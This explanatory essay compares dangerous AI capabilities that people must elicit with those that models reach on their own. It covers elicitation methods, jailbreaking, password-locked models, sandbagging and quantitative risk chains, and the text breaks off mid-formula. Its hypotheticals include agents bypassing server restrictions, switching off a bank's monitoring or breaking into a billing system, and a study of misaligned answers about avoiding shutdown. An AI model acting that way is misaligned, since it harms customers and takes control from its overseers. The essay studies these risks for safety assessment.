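# AI capabilities that need a human to elicit them and capabilities that models reach on their own: how the risks differ

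## What elicitation is and the two ways an AI capability can cause harm

Developers of large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The results depend on the tester as well as the model, because a model that fails a task under one set of instructions may complete it under another. Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do by writing better instructions, giving it tools, letting it compute for longer, or training it further.

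Human-elicited capabilities are dangerous capabilities that appear only when a person supplies instructions, software or training that the model would not have arrived at itself. Autonomously reached capabilities are those a model comes to exercise from ordinary inputs, through its own reasoning and actions, perhaps during an unrelated task. Human-elicited capabilities matter mainly because malicious people might use them. Autonomously reached ones can also lead to unintended harm, and a test designed with attackers in mind may give little information about that risk.

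### Why the same model gets different scores

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks or functions that a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions". The conditions belong in the definition because a language model builds its answer a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on all the text before it, including the question. Changing the question may therefore change the whole answer.

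Testers try to correct for this. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, and its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends asking the same question in several wordings, such as "How would you synthesize compound X?" and "What is the procedure to create X?". If the score stays similar, it probably reflects the model's knowledge and not a lucky phrase. However, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has seen large differences in success even between runs of the same task with an identical prompt and the model's randomness setting at zero.

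A success is therefore stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. When a model completes a task, the tester knows that it can, at least in that set-up. When it fails, it may lack the skill, the tester may have asked badly, or the model may have refused. It may also have performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. It asks testers to record the elicitation procedure along with the result, since the result means little without it.

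The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what better elicitation would draw out. It can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), equates the gains from elicitation with those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. A developer that tests with a bare question may therefore in effect be measuring a model trained with far less computation than the one it is about to release. The size of the gap on a particular task is hard to know in advance because, as AISI also reports, elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and between tasks.

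### The means of elicitation

The easiest way to elicit a capability is with a prompt, the text that a user submits. A programmer who fails with "fix this program" may succeed with "list the likely causes of the crash, test each in turn, then fix the program". Adding a few worked examples, known as few-shot prompting, can also help. Anyone with a chat window can write a prompt, but a good one may contain expert knowledge, because someone has to know which steps to ask for.

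A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. Without a scaffold, a user who asks for a program gets one untested attempt. In a scaffold with a command line, the same model can run its program, read the error message and correct the mistake. Some scaffolds also have several copies of a model criticise one another's answers.

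Extra computation at answering time helps a model by letting it write out intermediate steps before it answers, or make many attempts from which the user keeps the best. Bengio and colleagues print a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A system that replied at once answered with a sugar cube and defended that answer line by line. A system that first wrote out its reasoning considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly chose the coffee bean. Keeping the best of many attempts works only where the user can recognise a good one, which is easy for a program with automatic tests and much harder for a laboratory procedure. METR's protocol gives each task a computation budget of at least twice what the human labour for it would cost, which guards against failures that come only from stopping early.

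Fine-tuning is further training on extra data, which changes the model's internal parameters. After fine-tuning on a few thousand solved security exercises, a general model might solve new ones of a type it used to fail. *The Elicitation Game* compared fine-tuning with lighter methods. It used language models trained to reveal certain abilities only in response to a password, and tested which methods could bring the abilities out without it. Fine-tuning worked best. Few-shot prompting did fairly well, as did prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, was ineffective. Unlike someone testing an ordinary model, the researchers knew there were abilities to find, because they had hidden them themselves.

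Fine-tuning may also teach the model an ability it did not have, a problem that prompting mostly avoids. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a blog post from the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the example of a model that behaves harmfully only when the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do this from direct training. A tester who trained a model to do this and then saw it succeed would have learned almost nothing about the model as it was before training.

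Developers can also test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. If the public version declines to write an attack on a web server, the helpful-only version will usually make an attempt, and the tester can see whether the attack works. Outsiders seldom have such a version of a commercial model, but they may get close to one by jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get round the refusals, or by retraining a model whose parameters are public. According to Redwood Research, even a developer's helpful-only model may still avoid dangerous tasks unless its helpful-only training included some of them.

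Elicitation techniques vary a good deal in the skill and money they require. AISI points out that malicious users differ in their ability to apply the techniques, in the subject knowledge they need to write prompts and judge answers, and in the computing power they can get. A capability that a team of specialists brings out after a month of work may be out of reach for most people who would like to misuse it.

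### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Testers usually use elicitation to find out what a model can do, but what it does in ordinary work also depends on its propensities. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally define a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it "tends" to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be able to find the most productive allocation but still produce worse ones because a bias about age or gender distorts its choices.

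They also give the distinction a mathematical form. In the standard model of test performance, the probability of success on a task is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)),$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the test-taker, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity can hurt in either direction, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one that rises at a lower limit and one that falls at an upper limit, and get a hill with an ideal band in the middle. Their illustration is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest average payoff, at $15. A reckless system goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10, although both may be able to do the arithmetic.

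In their tests on six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either did alone. The four propensities were mild (one was a preference for red over blue), so this is weak evidence about rarer and more dangerous tendencies. But the researchers shifted the propensities by prompting, so a model's tendencies depend on conditions much as its capabilities do. The boundary between capabilities and propensities is also less exact than the definitions suggest. The Redwood Research post treats capabilities as skills, in contrast to propensities, but acknowledges that it has no precise way to tell the two apart.

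### Misuse and autonomy

A threat model describes how harm could happen. In a misuse threat model, a malicious person causes harm with a model's help. For example, a criminal who couldn't write the code for an attack on a hospital's network gets it from a model and launches the attack. The intent to harm comes from the criminal, so the model's own propensities matter mainly as an obstacle. If the model tends to refuse, the criminal has to find a way around the refusal.

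In an autonomy threat model, the model causes harm by its own actions, without anyone directing it to do so. Suppose a coding agent with access to a company's servers encounters a permission barrier during a task, bypasses it and exposes customer records. Better vetting of users would not have helped, because no attacker was involved. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the most severe outcome, in which people completely lose control of an AI system: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do so. Capability tests provide evidence about only the first condition.

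The word "autonomy" is also used more broadly. METR's protocol covers systems that can carry out harmful tasks from start to finish "without humans being the bottleneck", including a stolen model that the thief instructs to attack someone. Such a model works alone, but this is misuse in the sense above because a person chose the harm.

Companies set out their response to both dangers in frontier safety frameworks. These published policies state which capabilities would be dangerous, how the company tests for them and what it does when they appear. A capability threshold is the level of a capability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues describe a typical commitment, in which the developer will tighten security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully assist novices in making and using chemical, biological, radiological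 or nuclear weapons. In 2025 several developers strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that further testing would show the models were over a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention to test without underestimating a model's full capabilities as one of the things these policies share. That intention leaves largely open whose effort, and how much of it, should count as eliciting a capability.

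### One flaw and two models

Suppose a company releases a model called Larch 1. (Larch 1 and its successor, Larch 2, are fictional.) A popular program for unpacking compressed files has a serious flaw. The program reads from each file how much memory the contents need but doesn't check the number, so an attacker who falsifies it can take over the computer. Thousands of programmers give Larch 1 the program's code and ask it to look for mistakes. It suggests clearer variable names but misses the flaw.

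Then a security expert tries a three-part prompt, asking Larch 1 to list every place where the program relies on a number from the file, say what would happen at each one if the number were false, and write a test file that triggers the worst result. Larch 1 finds the flaw and writes a file that exploits it.

A year later the company releases Larch 2. A programmer at a web-hosting firm asks it to make the unpacking program run faster and gives it access to a test server. One of the sample files makes the program crash. Larch 2 traces the crash to the false number, works out that an outsider could use this flaw to take over the server, and writes a file that demonstrates this. The programmer had never heard of the flaw and had not mentioned security. Larch 2's next step depends on its propensities and its access. It may report the flaw and go back to the job, or it may use the flaw to get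 past a restriction on the server that is slowing the job down.

Both models would get the same mark on a capability test that included the expert's prompt, since each can find the flaw and exploit it. But Larch 1 produces an attack only when someone wants one and knows what to ask. Larch 2 can produce one while helping a programmer who neither wants an attack nor knows how to ask for it, and the model may carry it out before anyone has read its output. The questions are why the risks differ and how much we can learn about Larch 2 from a test that is informative about Larch 1.

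## Who can supply the prompt when a model "could" do something

A tester who reports that Larch 1 could attack the unpacking program means that it would do so if someone gave it the expert's prompt. Findings about dangerous capabilities are often conditional in this way. Philosophers of free will have long argued over a similar inference, that a person can do something because they would do it under some condition. Objections to that inference help explain why a test result may matter a great deal for misuse and much less for harm that a model causes on its own.

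### When "would, if" falls short of "can"

According to the conditional analysis of ability, a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses "trying", while other versions use "choosing" or "willing". The analysis fits many everyday cases, since a swimmer would swim if she tried and a non-swimmer would not. It also appealed to philosophers such as G. E. Moore who wanted to reconcile free will with determinism, the thesis that earlier events cause everything that happens. Even if a murderer's beliefs and desires caused him to shoot, it may still be true that he would have held his fire if he had chosen to, and on this analysis that is all it means to say that he could have.

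Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, objected that the murderer may have been unable to choose otherwise. In that case, it would still be true that he would have held his fire if he had chosen to, but he couldn't have done anything except shoot. To infer "he could have" from "he would have, if he had chosen", we also need "he could have chosen".

Lehrer (1968), in *Cans without Ifs*, gave the objection its best-known example. Someone offers a man a bowl of candy that contains small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would take it, but he can't bring himself to choose it and so is unable to touch one. Lehrer's argument is that three statements can all be true together:

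1. The man would take a red ball if he chose to.
2. He can take a red ball only if he chooses to.
3. He does not choose to.

Statements 2 and 3 imply that he can't take one. Statement 1 is compatible with them, so it doesn't by itself imply that he can.

Lehrer used the candy example to reply to Bruce Aune, who had attacked an earlier version of the argument. Aune pointed out that anyone who accepts the conditional analysis will deny that the three statements are compatible, because for that person statement 1 means that the man can take a red ball. Lehrer answered that he needed only a logically possible case, however odd. He added another, in which a demon has put a device in someone's brain that paralyses him whenever he fails to choose a certain act.

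Christopher Peacocke later tried to repair the analysis by requiring that the trying be a "close" possibility, meaning one we can't reasonably rely on not happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the aversion might be a passing, unpredictable mood. The man might then easily have tried to take the candy, but he still can't take it while the mood lasts. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, proposed instead that a person can do something if some action practically available to them would, if tried, lead to it.

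### What "could" means for a language model

Harding and Sharadin (2024) applied the conditional analysis to machine learning. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes their view as holding that a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". In their full account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the task is the best explanation of what its output is aimed at. Background conditions include the style of prompt, the scaffold and the method of picking each word from the model's probabilities.

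"Trying" here implies nothing about an inner life. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether a model is trying by changing the question. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "What is" becomes "What is the sum of". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything gets the original sum right but fails this test.

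The account explains refusals well. Training a model to refuse mostly makes it try less often, and leaves it about as likely to succeed when it does try. But Harding and Sharadin admit that Lehrer's problem still arises in an extreme case. If refusal training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, although most people would say it had lost the ability. They suggest that the repair by Mandelkern and colleagues could help. An action would count as available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to write text that performs it.

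The definition requires only that suitable background conditions exist, no matter who might find them. That's reasonable for comparing models at their best, but judging danger also requires knowing who could find those conditions. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it, but they leave the user's abilities for other work.

### The argument from who supplies the condition

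Applied to the two threat models, Chisholm's objection gives the following argument.

1. A test that elicits a dangerous capability establishes a conditional: the model would produce the dangerous result if it received a certain input.
2. The conditional leads to harm only if something brings its condition about.
3. In misuse, a person who wants the harm supplies the input, so the "can" belongs to the person and the model together, and Chisholm's objection loses its force.
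4. In autonomous harm nobody does this. The model has to bring the condition about itself, and the objection applies in full.
5. So one test result can establish a serious risk of misuse and leave the size of the autonomy risk open.

A test of a model with a given prompt or scaffold establishes a conditional, with some allowance for luck. Anthony Kenny gives the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in his life, which doesn't show that he has the ability to hit it. With dangerous capabilities, a single success may be enough to worry about. Fine-tuning is harder to fit into this account because Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a new one, so the conditional is about that model rather than the original.

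The condition must come about before there is harm, whoever was right about free will. Aune could insist that Lehrer's man is able to take the candy and would still have to agree that he takes no red balls from the bowl. The example of the passing mood counts against Peacocke's definition of ability, but his test of a close possibility gives the right answer in risk assessment, where we want to know whether we can rely on the condition not arising. If a model attempts an attack only on rare, unpredictable occasions, a company that runs it all day can't rely on those occasions never coming.

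The objection may matter in misuse too. Chisholm describes a shooting in which a second man forces the first man's finger onto the trigger, or hypnotises him, and he attributes the act to the second man. An attacker who prompts a model is in roughly the second man's position. However, the attacker may have a problem like that of Lehrer's man. He would get a working attack if he typed the expert's prompt, and the only thing stopping him is that he doesn't know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar example from Kenny, who, given a pack of cards, can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but can't pick a red one on request. Similarly, anyone can type a prompt, but far fewer people can type the right one on purpose.

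But unlike the man with the candy, the attacker wants the result and can look for a prompt that produces it. He can try variations and study the outputs, or buy a prompt that works. The objection therefore fails only to the extent that he could get such a prompt with the resources he has.

The claim about autonomous harm is too strong. Ordinary inputs may supply part of the condition by accident, as the crash did for Larch 2. A model also adds to its own input as it works. If it happens to write "first, list every place where the program relies on a number from the file", it has given itself a third of the expert's prompt, whereas Lehrer's man can't talk himself into choosing a red ball. The objection applies in full only if neither ordinary inputs nor the model's own steps ever produce the condition. Otherwise there is some probability that they will, and a test in which the tester types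 in the prompt doesn't measure that probability.

### Best result and expected result

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) writes a capability claim as $f|_A \approx g$, meaning that model $f$ has capability $g$ over the set of inputs $A$. For misuse, the relevant inputs are those an attacker can find, and for autonomy, they are those the model receives in ordinary work.

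Let $p$ stand for everything a model $m$ has at the start of a run, including the prompt, files and tools. Let $s_m(p)$ be the probability that the run ends in some dangerous result. A person $a$ with a budget $b$ of time and money can find a certain set of inputs, $F(a,b)$, which also depends on the person's skill. The best that this person can get from the model is

$$H_m(a,b) = \max_{p \in F(a,b)} s_m(p).$$

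Nobody searches for the best input in ordinary use. If $D$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs, the expected result is the average

$$O_m = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim D}\,[s_m(p)].$$

Both quantities include the model's own later steps, which we can bring into view by splitting a run after its first step:

$$s_m(p) = \sum_q r_m(q \mid p)\, s_m(q).$$

Here $r_m(q \mid p)$ is the probability that the model's first step, together with whatever its tools return, turns the input $p$ into the longer input $q$, which is the probability that the condition comes about. The factor $s_m(q)$ is the probability that the model succeeds once the condition holds. The same split applies at each later step. A tester who types $q$ directly measures only $s_m(q)$. The model's propensities have much of their effect through $r_m$, because they influence whether the model follows up a crash or ignores it.

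Suppose, for illustration, that both Larch models succeed 90% of the time with the expert's prompt ($H_m = 0.9$ for the expert). In ordinary work, Larch 1 produces an equivalent instruction on its own in one run out of 10,000, and Larch 2 does so in one out of five. If there is no other route to the attack, $O_m$ is 0.00009 for Larch 1 and 0.18 for Larch 2, which is 2,000 times as high.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that handle images as well as text. Its "natural capability" is the success rate on a task when the model gets no help with the steps that come before it. Its "intrinsic capability" is the success rate when the experimenters supply correct answers to those steps, which they write as

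$$P(X = 1 \mid do(A = 1)).$$

$X = 1$ means that the model succeeds at the task, and $A = 1$ means that the earlier steps are correct. The "do" operator, from the mathematics of causation, means that the experimenters set $A$ themselves, as a tester does with an expert prompt. If a model's intrinsic capability is high and its natural capability is low, it mainly struggles to get through the earlier steps unaided.

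Real models can also show a large gap between best and expected results. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) covers "non-causal solution frames", roughly, ways of resolving a problem that don't work through cause and effect. None appeared in 300 ordinary outputs, but when explicitly asked for one, GPT-5.2 Instant produced it in 25 of 30 attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 26 and Gemini 3 Pro in 24. A plain request was enough to elicit the behaviour, but the models had almost no tendency to show it without one. The behaviour is harmless, and the explicit requests were an exploratory addition to the study. With only 300 ordinary outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate also runs up to 1.2%.

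### Four combinations

We need cut-off points to sort capabilities by these quantities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two to sort tasks by a model's probability of success under a limited computing budget. Below a tiny value $\epsilon$ the model practically never succeeds, and above a higher value $\delta$ it succeeds reliably. In the table below, people can elicit a capability if $H_m$ is above $\delta$, and the model does not reach it if $O_m$ is below $\epsilon$. Many real cases will lie between the two values, and a disaster that happens in one run out of 1,000 still matters even though the model does not cause it reliably.

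| | The model reaches it in ordinary use | The model does not reach it in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **People can elicit it** | Larch 2 finds the flaw with the expert's prompt, and also while making the program faster. | Larch 1 finds the flaw only with the expert's prompt. |
| **People cannot elicit it** | After months of work on a bank's private systems, an agent finds a way to switch off the bank's monitoring. Outsiders can't recreate the setting and no one inside thinks to ask. | GPT-2 fails to write a working attack on a modern web browser, whatever the prompt. |

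In the bank example, the best result a person can elicit is lower than the result expected in ordinary use. This can happen only when the person can't supply some of the ordinary inputs. If they could supply all of them, their best result would be at least as high as the expected one, because a maximum is never below an average. An outsider doesn't have the bank's code or the agent's notes from earlier months. Even testers inside the bank may have trouble if the model performs worse whenever its input looks like a test.

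A capability's place in the table also depends on the time and skill of the person prompting the model. A beginner with a free afternoon may be unable to elicit Larch 1's attack until the expert publishes the prompt. By the next day, anyone who can copy and paste may be able to do it.

### Cases near the line

Suppose a model writes attack code only when its input contains a password of twelve random lower-case letters, which only one person knows. That person can elicit the capability by typing the password. Anyone else would have to search $26^{12}$ possibilities, or about 95 million billion, which would take some 3,000 years at a million guesses a second. Like Kenny with his cards, they can type a password but not the right one on request. So the capability is human-elicited for one person and out of reach for everyone else, unless they can get round the password by fine-tuning, as in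 *The Elicitation Game*. *Foundational Challenges* describes a view on which a model has a capability if it contains the internal circuitry for it, even if that circuitry is never active. In that sense this model has the capability all along, but we would still need to know who could use it.

A user who states only a broad goal leaves the method to the model, whether or not the goal is harmful. One user writes "get me into this company's payroll server", and the model works out how. Another writes "cut our hosting bill by half", and the model breaks into the hosting firm's billing system to do it. Neither prompt contains any expertise, but only the first case is misuse, because only the first user chose the harm. A human-elicited capability depends on a person for the method, whereas misuse depends on a person for the harmful purpose. The same person usually supplies both when a model needs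 expert prompting. If the model can find the method itself, even an unskilled user may be dangerous.

The hint may also come from a web page. Suppose Larch 1 looks up documentation while improving the unpacking program and finds a forum post that recommends the expert's three steps. It follows them and builds the attack, though neither the user nor the model thought of the method. Chisholm describes a public official with some moral scruples who would never solicit a bribe, but who would succumb if he saw someone leaving $10,000 in cash behind his garage. The fact that he never asks for money is poor evidence of how he will behave once it is there. Larch 1's record on requests that contain no hint is similarly poor evidence of how it will behave when it browses the web, so $D$ has to include the pages it is likely to read. If someone planted the post to make models build attacks, that person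 is in the position of Chisholm's hypnotist and the case is misuse. If the poster only wanted to help programmers, it is autonomous harm, even though the post and the model's response could be identical in both cases.

A hint may also be wrong. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* measures "resilience capability", the success rate when the experimenters supply false answers to the earlier steps. Comparing it with natural capability shows whether false answers make a model do worse than it does unaided or still help it reach the right answer. If they still help, even a confused forum post could lead the model to a dangerous result.

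Finally, a model may write prompts for copies of itself. Suppose one copy of Larch 2 divides up a job and sends a second copy the same three-part instruction the expert used, which it has composed itself. The second copy is in the same position as Larch 1 with the expert, but no human has elicited anything. Whether the prompt came from the model itself depends on what we count as the model. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating whatever stays fixed across all tests as part of the model, and they regard a complex enough scaffold as creating a new model. If the whole group of copies is $m$, the instruction is one of its own later steps and belongs in $r_m$.

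Models can already take the tester's role to some extent. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025), one model acts as a "scientist" that designs tasks to find out what a "subject" model can do. People set up that search and wanted its results, so it's only a partial precedent for an agent that starts a search during other work. But a model that can write the expert's prompt itself no longer needs the expert. Whether it writes that prompt depends on its propensities and the job it is doing, and the gap between $H_m$ and $O_m$ could close even if the model gets no better at carrying out the attack.

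## How each route turns a capability into an expected number of harms

A one-in-10-million chance of disaster is negligible if 200 attackers each have it, but if it applies to each of 50 million daily runs, it means about five disasters a day. $H_m$ is the best result one person can get out of a model, and $O_m$ is the expected result of a run. To estimate the harm, we also need to know how many people try and how many runs there are.

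### The misuse chain

Let $N$ be the number of people who want to cause a certain kind of harm, $t$ the chance that one of them tries to do it with the model's help, $e$ the chance that someone who tries finds a working elicitation method within their budget, and $w$ the chance that the rest of the plot then succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

$$E_{\text{misuse}} = N \times t \times e \times w.$$

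As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people would like to shut down a hospital's network and 2% of them try, which makes 200 attackers. A fifth of the attackers find a prompt that works, and 5% of those manage everything else, such as getting into the network and staying there unnoticed. Each attacker then has a 1% chance of success, and the expected number of attacks is two. If the attackers succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is

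$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

Any given attacker will almost certainly fail, but a successful attack is still likely.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar chain for nine types of cyberattack. Its factors are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. Nine security experts estimated how these factors would change for one type of attack as models got better at two security benchmarks, and language models simulating experts did the same for the other eight. All four factors contributed to the increase in risk, and none dominated. The chain has no separate factor for elicitation, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

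*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring $e$. It describes a developer that pays a team to get harmful requests past a model's safeguards and records how long each success takes. The developer combines these times with an estimate of how long a novice would keep trying. Safeguards then reduce risk by taking up attackers' time, even if everyone could eventually get past them. This measures only the effort of evading refusals, so for a capability like Larch 1's, we would have to add the time it takes to work out the expert's prompt.

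### The autonomy chain

For harm that a model causes on its own, let $R$ be the number of runs per day, $c$ the chance that a run meets the right circumstances, $k$ the chance that the model reaches the capability in those circumstances, and $h$ the chance that it then acts harmfully. The expected number of harmful events per day is

$$E_{\text{autonomy}} = R \times c \times k \times h.$$

If the dangerous result is the harmful act itself, $O_m$ is the product of the last three factors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has 50 million runs a day. It meets a crash like the one in Larch 2's test file in 1 in 1,000 runs, works out an attack in 1 in 100 of those, and uses the attack in 1 in 100 of the runs where it has worked one out. The model then uses an attack in 1 in 10 million runs, or five times a day.

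The number of runs depends on ordinary customers. If sales double, the expected number of accidents doubles too, even though the model hasn't changed and there may be no more attackers than before.

Some researchers already use similar factors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts its evidence on AI agents inside four companies into means, motive and opportunity. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies three scores, for misaligned motive, harmful capability and the ability to evade monitoring. The product's correlation with how often models failed in simulated scenarios was 0.84 across 13 models and 0.57 across individual pairs of model and scenario. This is some support for multiplying, but the researchers built each scenario to combine a motive, a capability and a way of evading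 the monitor, so a score with the same three parts was more likely to predict failures. The scores also aren't probabilities, so we can use them to rank models by risk but not to estimate how many events to expect.

### What 10,000 clean runs rule out

Suppose a developer tests the model in the example on 10,000 realistic runs. At a rate of one harmful event per 10 million runs, the chance of seeing even one is about 0.1%. The test will almost certainly detect no harmful events, even though the released model will cause five a day.

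We can also ask how high the rate could be after a clean test. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate $p$ at which 10,000 runs would still have a 5% chance of showing nothing:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}.$$

A limit of 3 events per 10,000 runs would allow up to 15,000 events a day across 50 million daily runs. To lower the limit to five events a day, the developer would need 30 million test runs without an event. If 200 attackers made one attempt each, and their attempts were like the 10,000 in the test, the original limit would allow up to 0.06 expected successes.

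Small tests miss rare behaviour in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one answer to each, built by always choosing the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model complied at least once for 74% of the requests.

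### What the chains leave out

Both chains treat each attempt or run as independent of the others. For misuse, the most important exception is that once someone has found a prompt, anyone can copy it without effort. Suppose the prompt is so obscure that each of the 200 attackers has only a 0.1% chance of finding it, and the rest of the plot still succeeds 5% of the time. If they all work alone, the expected number of attacks is 0.01. There is an 18% chance that at least one of them finds the prompt. If the first to find it posts it online and the others use it, the expected number of attacks in that case is ten. The overall expectation is then 1.8 attacks, about 180 times as many as when they work alone.

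Clymer and colleagues take this into account. They define a universal jailbreak as an automatic or trivially easy way of rewriting any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. The developer they describe searches social media and black markets for jailbreaks, buys those that a novice could afford, and updates its defences every 24 hours. These updates can limit how long a copied prompt works on a model that the developer hosts, but not on one whose parameters people have downloaded. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies expected harm by an exposure factor that depends on how a company releases its model. The factor can be higher for downloadable models than for public online access, since users can copy and retrain them and remove their safeguards.

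Attackers also tend to succeed or fail together, because they face the same safeguards. In the first example, each had a 1% chance of success. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the safeguards have a hole, in which case each attacker succeeds 10% of the time, and a 90% chance that they have none and everyone fails. The expected number of successful attacks is still two, but the chance of at least one falls from 87% to 10%, and if any happen, we should expect about 20. Emergency services that could cope with two attacks might not cope with 20. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model neglects correlation between the stages of an attack.

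Copies of one model have even more in common than attackers do, because they run on the same parameters. An average of five harmful events a day could mean about five every day, or none all year except for 1,825 on the day a faulty software update puts millions of runs in the same situation that prompts harmful behavior. Small changes in the input may also change the rate of harm sharply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the model Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A popular application that begins every request with the same few sentences could therefore change the rate in all its runs at once.

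The chains give every harmful event the same weight, however severe it is. An attacker can choose to hit a hospital on a night when it is short of staff. A model that bypasses a restriction to finish a job may only delete some temporary files, so five accidents a day could matter less than two attacks a year. We can multiply each chain's total by the average harm per event, as Murray and colleagues do for attacks, but averages are hard to estimate when a few disasters account for much of the harm. Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to follow this pattern and suggest modelling the extremes separately. The contrast between attacks and accidents also weakens if a model has harmful aims of its own, because it could then choose its target and timing as an attacker would.

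### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Few testers can carry out 30 million runs, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from smaller samples. A query that fails once may work on the thousandth attempt, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly generated answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A test with one answer per query records only success or failure, while elicitation probabilities also show how close the failed queries came to producing the behaviour.

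Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it grows with $n$ roughly according to

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ are positive constants. They estimate both from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. For example, suppose that $Q$ is one in $10^6$ for 100 queries and one in $10^4$ for 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula implies that it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase. We should then expect about one in 460 for 10,000 queries and one in 60 for 100,000.

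To test this on misuse, they had a helpful-only model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the target model would answer with one particular sentence of harmful instructions, which is quick to compute. They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary from the company where most of the researchers worked, gives 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Some misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were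 too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

To forecast misaligned behaviour that no attacker elicits, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that tell a model what role to play, for work in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method, when no prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two answers may also be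 a poor guide to what it does in open-ended work.

Their forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but going from 10,000 test runs to 50 million in a single day requires 3.7. They also assumed that deployment queries come from the same source as test queries and that adversaries don't adapt. Determined attackers do adapt, which is a serious problem for the misuse chain. The assumption about queries is more plausible for ordinary use, at least until people start giving the model new kinds of work.

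Later methods estimate the probabilities themselves more cheaply. Angell and colleagues use activation steering to make an unsafe version of a model that often gives harmful answers. They draw $n$ answers $x_i$ from it and compute

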